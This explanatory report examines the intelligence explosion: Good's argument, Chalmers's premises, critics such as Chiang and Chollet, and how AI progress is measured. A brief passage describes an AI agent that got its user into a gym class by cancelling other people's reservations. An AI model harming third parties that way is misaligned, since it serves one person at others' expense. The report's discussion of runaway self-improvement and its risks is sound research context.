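# The intelligence explosion, and the claim that a general AI is the one wish that grants infinitely many wishes

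## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which help to make better ones still, and the abilities of AI rise far faster than before. The name comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines". Good thought that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

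The argument is short, and most of its force comes from the definition. Anyone who grants that a machine beats every person at everything intellectual also grants that it beats every person at designing machines. That does not settle how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to build. Good also left implicit that the step repeats. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the idea as one AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better than the last at AI research and at everything else.

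### One wish, two claims

In fairy tales, the clever thing to ask a genie for is more wishes, but storytellers often forbid this. The genie in Daily Science Fiction's *A Wish*, for example, cites a sub-clause against it. General AI has been described as the one wish that gets around the rule and grants infinitely many wishes. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, put the same idea more soberly in its motto, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

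The image combines two claims. The first is that one wish leads to more wishes, because an AI good enough at AI research makes better AI. The second is that those wishes then come true, because intelligence is a means to almost anything else people want. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an explosion, and an end to the human race among the dangers.

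Either claim could hold without the other. If AI research fed on itself and within a year produced systems that no person could match at software or mathematics, a new drug would still need trials in patients. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take the prospect of an explosion very seriously, but concede that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. If AI instead stalled at about the level of a good scientist, a company with enough chips could still run a million copies of it, and those copies might grant many wishes without ever improving themselves. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that arguments about AI safety should centre on self-improvement.

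Writers on AI have more often used the genie to warn that a wish can come true in a form nobody wanted. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes genies for which no wish is safe. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives real examples, including an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. That worry is about whether people would like what they got, and it doesn't affect the two claims in the image, which are about whether AI would have the power to deliver it.

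### The loop in four links

Today's leading AI systems are models, which are very large collections of numbers. Developers train a model by having it work through enormous amounts of data and practice problems, adjusting the numbers slightly each time to improve its answers. Compute is the computing power they use to train a model, run it afterwards and test ideas for the next one. They test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score is evidence of ability, but a model that scores well may not do as well in real work.

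Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed a thousand chips for a month to reach some benchmark score, and this year's methods need five hundred, then algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The loop that might produce an explosion runs through this quantity:

1. AI systems do AI research. They write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next.
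2. The research raises algorithmic efficiency. Someone or something finds a better training method or better data, and the same result costs less compute.
3. Higher efficiency raises capability. On the same chips a developer can train a better model, or run more copies of the model it already has.
4. More capable AI does more research, and the next gain in efficiency comes sooner or turns out larger.

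For the last link, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. By comparison, leading companies now employ thousands.

This kind of feedback already exists in chip design, where better chips power the tools that engineers use to design the next ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may be different because it can take over a growing share of the research, so that each advance speeds up more of the remaining work. They focus on software because an improved model can be put to work on its successor almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, training methods and data on a fixed stock of chips.

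The same paper lists four frictions that can slow the loop. Some research tasks may resist automation, which limits how much of the research AI can do. Ideas may become harder to find, so that each doubling of research effort yields a smaller efficiency gain than the last. Experiments need compute and training needs data, and adding a million AI researchers does not by itself bring more of either. Finally, some steps take time. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for it to finish. Improvement compounds if the gain from one round of the loop outweighs what these frictions take away in the next, and fades if it does not.

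### AGI and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do essentially every intellectual task a person can do. Some writers require more. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, requires a machine at least as good as any human at any cognitive task, and Good's machine had to be far better than any human.

The loop may not need AGI to start, since skill at AI research would be enough. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work because it happens almost entirely on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. Progress beyond AGI also doesn't have to come from the loop. *What comes after AGI?* (2026), by Google DeepMind researcher Tim Genewein, lists the loop as one of four paths from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models and more data, new technological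 paradigms, and better coordination among AI agents.

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people use the term differently. Ord applies it to everything from AI that helps human researchers to AI that does all of the work, and he includes cases in which the gains soon taper off. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), reserves it for a system that gets better at getting better, and wrote at the time that no such software existed. AI companies also disagree. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some of them count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only a fully autonomous process, so one company could announce that it had achieved RSI while another in the same position announced that it had not. This report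 uses the term broadly, to mean that AI systems contribute to making better AI systems, which contribute more in turn, though people may still do part of the work.

The phrase can also suggest a single program that rewrites its own code, which is possible but isn't the version closest to current practice. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that the direct path to an explosion is automating AI research and development, and that this path doesn't naturally involve an agent that transforms itself.

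Even literal self-improvement need not produce dramatic gains. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs run faster. If a programmer repeatedly applies it to itself, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, but after a few more passes the recursive process yields no further improvement.

### Faster, accelerating and singular

Much confusion about the explosion comes from treating three patterns of growth as one. In an invented case, algorithmic efficiency doubles every twelve months while only people do the research. The three patterns differ in how AI might change the doubling times.

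| Pattern | Successive doubling times, in months | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12, 12, 12, … | 8-fold |
| Faster progress | 6, 6, 6, … | 64-fold |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4, … | about 1,750-fold |
| Singular growth | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | past every finite level by month 24 |

Faster progress is a one-time increase in pace. AI might double the pace, as a good tool could, but the pace then stays at that level. In self-sustaining acceleration, the pace keeps rising without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. A company that speeds up by buying ever more chips therefore has not shown that its acceleration is self-sustaining.

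Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the modelled quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. The bottom two rows of the table differ in whether their doubling times add up to a finite total. If successive doublings take twelve months, six, three, one and a half and so on, the total is twenty-four months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If they instead take twelve months, six, four, three and so on (twelve divided by one, two, three, four), the total grows without limit, so growth keeps accelerating but never reaches a date at which the model breaks down. Ord complains that a common way of modelling the explosion conflates the two kinds of growth.

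He is also unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real quantity will go to infinity. Modellers typically expect their equation to stop fitting before the date at which it reaches infinity, much as exponential growth describes a young animal population well only until food or space runs out. A singular model can still accurately describe the years before it stops fitting.

Definitions of "intelligence explosion" differ along the same lines. Chalmers means a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, each of which designs the next. He distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines only think faster and faster. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration, caused by AI, that fits years of advances into months or less. This report stays close to their usage and defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capabilities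 rise far faster than before. The definition doesn't require infinite growth or endless acceleration, so a period of rapid progress that greatly improved AI and then levelled off would count.

### Where the idea came from

*Good 1964*, a blog post about Good's paper, reproduces a note in which he says he developed it from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Yampolskiy quotes a related passage by the mathematician John von Neumann, printed in 1966, on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann held that this process degenerates below a certain critical size, but that above it each machine can produce others more complex and more capable than itself. Much of the present dispute is about which side of such a threshold AI research lies on, the side where improvement fades or the side where it explodes.

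Academics mostly ignored Good's paper when it came out. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added speed to the argument, with a calculation in which faster machines shorten the wait for the next improvement. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and made it famous with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge noted that von Neumann had already used the word for ordinary technical progress that keeps accelerating, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. The word came to cover so many ideas that Chalmers separated a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable results) from a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity), and took Good's mechanism as the core sense.

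Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 work by Yudkowsky. In 2008 Yudkowsky put the idea at the centre of a long public argument with the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

These writers' predicted dates have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay he later disowned, expected the singularity by 2021. Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence, which has not yet run out. The misses are a reason to distrust confident timetables. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the failed forecasts were about when machines would become good enough to start the loop, and nobody has yet seen what happens once they are.

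### Who expects it now

For most of its history, the idea was discussed on internet forums and in popular books. It gained backing from prominent AI researchers in September 2026, when Chan and colleagues published their warning. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, also points to OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, whose own companies are automating AI research.

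Their case rests partly on figures from those companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. They argue that if AI took over all AI research, returns to research stayed at their estimated level, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that productivity gains so far have been too small to set off an explosion. They want governments to monitor the companies' automation of research, work out how to steer or constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects, all before it begins, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow afterwards.

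The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) is one of the doubters. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he sees no sign yet that AI progress has accelerated, and he expects diminishing returns to offset much of the gain from automation. Others now expect superintelligence sooner than they did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he thought it was most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030.

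The camps can be closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Later that month, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo compared their odds that an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, the more sceptical, said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Both thought a plan was needed even at 20%.

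## The step from doing any intellectual task to designing a better AI

Forecasts like these rely on Good's inference that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. But his definition compares the machine with individual people, while leading AI systems are designed by companies whose research staffs can number in the thousands and build on tools and results from far more people outside. A machine could be a better designer than anyone alive and still achieve less in a year than such a staff.

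### Chalmers's premises

In 2010 Chalmers rewrote the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

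1. People will eventually create AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow fairly quickly.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow fairly quickly too.
4. AI++ will therefore exist one day.

Each line assumes that there is no "defeater", which is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two, so his conclusion is more modest than most talk of an explosion. If machines took thirty years to get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers would be right, but Chan and colleagues might not call it an explosion, because they use the word to mean years of advances squeezed into months.

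Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, and that people may one day simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second premise relies on what he calls extendible methods, which developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction isn't extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but doing it better doesn't create more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, since people can usually improve a learning algorithm once they have one that works. Both premises look safer now than they did in 2010, when Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

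The third premise contains Good's step. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the gap in intelligence between them. If every system can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, and δ is a fixed ratio, then enough generations will reach any level of intelligence, including AI++. This depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

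The outcome depends heavily on the thesis. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also considers a sequence in which each machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the gains halve, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. That sequence never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

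The thesis only has to hold within one family of systems, for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Chalmers gives only a little evidence for it. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that a small advantage can decide whether somebody makes a breakthrough, but not that another advantage of the same size would bring another breakthrough, which the thesis requires.

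In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that Chalmers's defence fails and that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. A writer at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, finds it very plausible that designing machines is like playing chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, and so doubts Good's word "unquestionably". Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) find neither side fully convincing in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments about catastrophic risk. They ask whether the thesis makes sense, because "10% more intelligent" means something only if intelligence is a quantity that can be multiplied. If people can only rank systems by intelligence, an increase in intelligence has no measurable size, so nothing can be proportionate to it.

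They also think the thesis is less outlandish than it sounds, because the improvement may be indirect. A more intelligent system might give human engineers an idea for improving a different system, and the idea might take years of trial and error to work. But improvement by this route would lack much of the speed that makes an explosion alarming.

The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. Chalmers runs it with any "self-amplifying" capacity, meaning one where having more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. His example is programming ability. In this version, other abilities, such as doing science or keeping the peace, explode only if they increase along with programming ability, or if better programmers can build systems that have them.

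Chalmers acknowledges several possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to create anything cleverer than themselves, or each gain may be smaller than the last. The skill that AIs keep improving may also have little to do with anything people care about. Disasters and resource shortages could interrupt the process, but he thinks motives are the likelier obstacle. People may not want to build such systems, or may stop one another from doing so, and the systems themselves may decline to build successors. When Chalmers raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't prevent such research, because a foreign power would then get there first. Bales and colleagues likewise expect that, because states and companies compete with their rivals, any decision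 not to build such systems will be local and temporary.

In a footnote, Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the ability. Much of the current disagreement is about shortages of chips and experiments. A critic could therefore accept all the numbered premises and still expect no explosion, by arguing that such a shortage is a defeater and already exists.

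### What the word "general" delivers

By definition, an AGI can do AI research. But an AI equal to one good engineer can design AI no better than that engineer can. A company with 1,000 engineers that adds one such system has, in effect, 1,001. For progress to become much faster, the system would have to be copied many times, work much faster than an engineer, or be more capable than the best research teams.

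Copies are the easiest to get, because duplicating software takes little effort, while an engineer takes decades to raise and train. Greater speed can shorten a job whose steps must be done in order, which extra copies can't do. The last column of the table, whose figures are invented, shows this for a job that would take one engineer a year.

| Workforce | Engineer-years of work in one year | Time for a one-year chain of steps |
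|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human engineers | 1,000 | 12 months |
| 10,000 AI copies at human speed | 10,000 | 12 months |
| 1,000 AI copies at ten times human speed | 10,000 | about 5 weeks |
| 10,000 AI copies at ten times human speed | 100,000 | about 5 weeks |

The two middle rows represent the same amount of work, and they are equally good for fixing a list of separate bugs. But only the faster copies help with a long proof, or with a design in which each decision depends on the one before. The figures also assume that the AI works only during office hours; if it worked day and night, they would improve about fourfold.

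All of this measures effort, and progress may rise much less. Vinding thinks that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy. Yudkowsky guesses at the size of the loss in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and who have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology, and suggests they might progress only 50 times as fast. If only their processors ran a thousand times faster, he would expect at most a fivefold gain. Nobody has measured either number. If the first is roughly right, a laboratory with such researchers could do about fifty years of AI research in one year, even with 95% of the extra thinking wasted.

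Ability beyond the best teams is harder to get and could matter more. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently, so one superior mind doesn't need as much brainpower as all its competitors together. But 10,000 copies of a merely good AI engineer may combine inefficiently too. Yudkowsky attributes the inefficiency to the slowness of human speech. AI systems could certainly communicate faster, though the copies would still share any blind spots from their common training.

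In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers argues that faster and more numerous AIs could come very close to an intelligence explosion, even if no algorithm were much cleverer than the human brain. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. That takes a speed-up of about 160 million, even before accounting for the number of people involved. AI systems could start building better AI without such an extreme speed-up. Human teams already produce better AI every year, so AI systems that only matched the members of those teams could carry on the same work. The word "general" doesn't specify how much faster they would do it.

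### Being clever and knowing how

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang disputed Good's inference in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay published in The New Yorker in March 2021. Chiang argues that being intelligent doesn't tell anyone how to make something more intelligent. By Good's reasoning, a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to turn someone with an IQ of 300 into someone with an IQ of 350, and Chiang sees no reason to believe that intelligence works that way. He also doubts that speed would be enough. He compares an AI as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year, to a person locked in a room for a century with nothing to do but one programming task.

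A blog post called *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* answers that the steps can be smaller. Perhaps nobody with an IQ of 300 could produce someone with an IQ of 350, but producing a 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would cover the distance. This argument assumes the proportionality thesis, because it works only if the fiftieth step is about as easy as the first. The post has a better answer to Chiang's claim that believers in an explosion imagine hidden "intelligence knobs", which a system could turn without understanding how it works. It replies that AI developers do have such a knob, compute, and that they build capable systems whose inner workings they don't understand. But compute is an outside input that a company increases by buying more chips, so the example is weak evidence about a loop that runs on a fixed stock of them.

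Chalmers had met a similar objection from the engineer Igor Aleksander, who held that designing a greater-than-human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution require neither. This seems right, and it describes how AI companies work. Researchers change something in the way they train a model, measure the result, and keep the change if it helps. An AI that could do this as well as they do wouldn't need a theory of intelligence. Chiang is correct that high intelligence isn't itself a method for producing more of it, and that is a problem for anyone who tries to derive an explosion from the definition alone. But the field already has a method, so the practical argument depends only on whether AI can take it over.

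### Environment, culture and friction

François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building AI, objects on different grounds. His essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argues that intelligence can't be separated from a body, an environment and a culture. He says that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild can't acquire language when they return to society. Exceptionally clever people don't take over the world, he argues, because their surroundings limit what they can do. He believes most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions, so civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI. He thinks that AI will be no more able than a single person to create something greater than itself. Chiang also believes that recursive self-improvement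 happens at the level of civilisation, and even *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog post written against his essay, mostly accepts this.

Yudkowsky usually replies by asking why the argument doesn't apply to chimpanzees, which also depend on an environment and an upbringing. That didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. He also says that the range of ability among humans is a poor guide to the range of possible minds, since all humans share nearly the same brain. He grants that any mind needs some experience of a new problem, but doesn't accept that it must need a lot. His favourite evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. It started from nothing and in three days far surpassed the best humans, who had centuries of accumulated theory to draw on.

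The rejoinder deals well with the idea that environment puts a ceiling on intelligence. Chalmers answered critics who raised culture by saying that developers could build it in, and training a model on an enormous amount of human writing goes some way towards that. Chollet's picture of AI as confined to extremely narrow tasks was accurate enough in 2017 but no longer is. AlphaGo Zero, however, proves less than Yudkowsky wants. A computer can play a vast number of games of Go, and the rules determine who won, whereas an AI researcher has to wait for experiments to run on real chips and may then disagree with colleagues about what they showed.

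Chollet's other, stronger argument is that growing obstacles slow self-improvement. He observes that science already improves its own tools and receives exponentially growing resources, yet advances at a roughly steady pace. He doubts that physics achieved more between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. Researchers take longer to train, each knows a narrower field, and people in large groups spend more of their time coordinating. Companies show a similar pattern. Vinding quotes a 2010 argument by Naam that a chipmaker like Intel, whose products help to design their successors, is already a self-improving superintelligence. Such firms grew fast and then slowed down.

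Chollet overstates his case when he says that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. The world economy has done so for a long time, as MIRI's reply points out. But Yudkowsky largely concedes the point about recent science. He agrees that progress has been roughly linear, blames bureaucracies, and says he wouldn't expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble, though he has no example of such an agent. His argument about education is stronger. Every human scientist starts from zero and needs decades to reach the frontier, whereas anyone can copy a trained AI with its knowledge intact. Copying would remove the part of the friction that comes from human lifetimes and memory, but if the remaining discoveries are harder than the earlier ones, it wouldn't make them easier.

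### Whose self improves

In November 2026, Salvaggio asked in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in that phrase is. The question is fair because the old model doesn't change when a company builds its next one. People and many running copies of the old model work together to produce a new model.

The most literal version of an AI designing a better AI is a system that edits itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is worthwhile. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented one and that the practical obstacles were large. Two years later, when Schmidhuber claimed that his machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion, Chalmers advised caution because the implementations lagged far behind the theory. Today's AI agents can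 edit the ordinary software around them, but the model at their core is the product of a training run.

Good and Chalmers instead imagined a system that designs a separate successor, which then designs the next. No company has reported an AI that does this without people. In June 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, so Anthropic still treated this as a future event.

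At some AI laboratories, such as Anthropic, AI systems do some of the work. The "self" in this kind of self-improvement is the whole organisation, including its people and chips.

The argument for an explosion still works if the laboratory, rather than a single program, is what improves itself. It requires that a better model help the laboratory to produce the next one sooner, or to make a larger improvement. The next model need not be the same program as the one that helped to build it. Yudkowsky has long allowed for this, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. Bales and colleagues describe an indirect route that also fits a laboratory, in which one system gives engineers an idea for improving another.

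Salvaggio's second point, which this answer doesn't address, is that any loop of improvement needs a signal for distinguishing better from worse. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and developers reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Nothing comparable can check whether a research question was worth asking. Salvaggio fears that many copies of one model, left to themselves, will converge on the same few ideas.

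He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to AI agents. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design the experiments, run them and evaluate the results. The human researchers then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They didn't use feedback, and they continued with approaches that had obviously failed.

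Salvaggio expects believers to reply that later models will do better. The models may, since the experiment tested only what agents could do that summer. A more immediate reply is that a laboratory doesn't have to leave its agents to work alone. Its researchers can pick the questions and drop the failures while AI does the coding and runs the experiments. The loop then works without a machine with good research judgement, but the people who supply that judgement work at human speed and can't be copied.

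## What quantity is supposed to grow

An organisation that improves itself has to get better at something, and in the argument for an explosion that something is usually intelligence. Bales and colleagues doubted that a phrase like "10% more intelligent" has a clear meaning. Most people who used both would agree that OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than its GPT-4, but hardly anyone could say by what percentage.

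### Ranking and measuring

Claims about an intelligence explosion need a measure of intelligence with equal units and a true zero. To say that progress has sped up is to compare the size of this year's improvement with last year's, which requires units that are the same size all along the scale. To say that intelligence grows by 10% a generation requires a zero from which to take percentages. The finishing order of a race shows who was faster, but not whether the winner won by a second or by an hour. Timing the runners gives that margin in equal units, and because time has a true zero, it also shows whether one runner took twice as long as another.

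Even with a good scale, "accelerating" can refer to absolute or relative growth. Thorstad points out that after a rise from 1 to 2, a rise to 3 keeps the same pace in absolute terms, but keeping the same pace in relative terms takes a rise to 4. Exponential growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms. It can also be slower than it sounds, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

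Benchmark scores are better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but it isn't halfway to automating mathematics. If the next model solves 60 more, it may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that those 60 problems share. Sometimes even the ranking is unclear, as when one model solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest ones, and another solves 60% and 5%.

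In an intelligence explosion, scores on existing benchmarks would rise quickly and then stop at 100%, whether the models could only just answer the hardest question or could answer much harder ones.

### The same progress on different scales

Chess has a more natural unit, because players can be compared by how often they beat one another. Ord uses chess to show that a good unit still leaves a choice of scale. In the Bradley–Terry statistical model, every player has a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A player of strength 10 wins ten games against a player of strength 1 for every game lost. Elo scores, the usual chess ratings, are a logarithm of this strength, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

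Suppose that a chess program gains 100 Elo points a year, while a rival that started level with it never improves. Leaving draws aside, their matches would go like this:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Over the same games, the chess program improves linearly if measured by Elo, exponentially if measured by its odds of winning, and hardly at all after year 8 if measured by the share of games it wins. Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is better described as linear or exponential, and the same problem applies to overall measures of AI.

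Taking a logarithm can also hide acceleration. If a quantity's successive doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, the number of doublings, measured by the logarithm, grows roughly exponentially. Taking the logarithm again gives a nearly straight line.

Singular growth is still singular when measured in doublings, because the number of doublings goes to infinity on the same date as the original quantity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too, so if one has a singularity, the other does as well. Someone looking for singular growth therefore doesn't need to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

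This result is less useful in practice than in theory, because whether growth is singular depends on how the curve behaves at arbitrarily high levels, and researchers only have data from a finite part of it. Ord concludes that such data can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve's shape.

Some speed-ups can be described without any scale. Ord imagines AI moving ten times as fast along the path it would have taken with human researchers alone, so that each year brings a decade of progress. Changing the scale relabels the points on that path but doesn't change when AI reaches them. Chan and colleagues make the same kind of comparison when they speak of years of advances in months. But somebody has to estimate how long people alone would have taken, and the further AI gets ahead of them, the more that estimate becomes guesswork.

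### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. The method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe, is much like Elo with benchmarks as the opponents. Its equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

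Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The benchmarks overlap enough to form a chain, so the method can compare an early model with a recent one even if no single test suits both.

Only the difference between C and D matters, so the researchers had to choose a zero and a unit. They set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, and Epoch's public index uses a different scale. Saying that one model has twice the capability of another is therefore meaningless. Differences between models mean more, but they depend on the assumed curve. A rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88% only because of the shape of σ.

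The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, nearly linearly. Ho and colleagues also found that these capabilities track the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well. By their conversion, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold every year. The same progress therefore looks steady on one graph and exponential on the other, as with Elo and the odds.

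During an explosion the index should bend upwards. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and with moderate noise their method detected it within two to three months. It also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations, on average, when the pace hadn't changed. In the real data it found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024. But their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so improvements in those skills raise the index more than improvements in others. To keep the index useful during an explosion, people would also have to keep producing tests that the best models couldn't already pass.

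### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI in hours of human work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled professionals on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. They estimate it from the equation

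chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is nearly Epoch's equation, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster. It also reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which is a form of singular growth.

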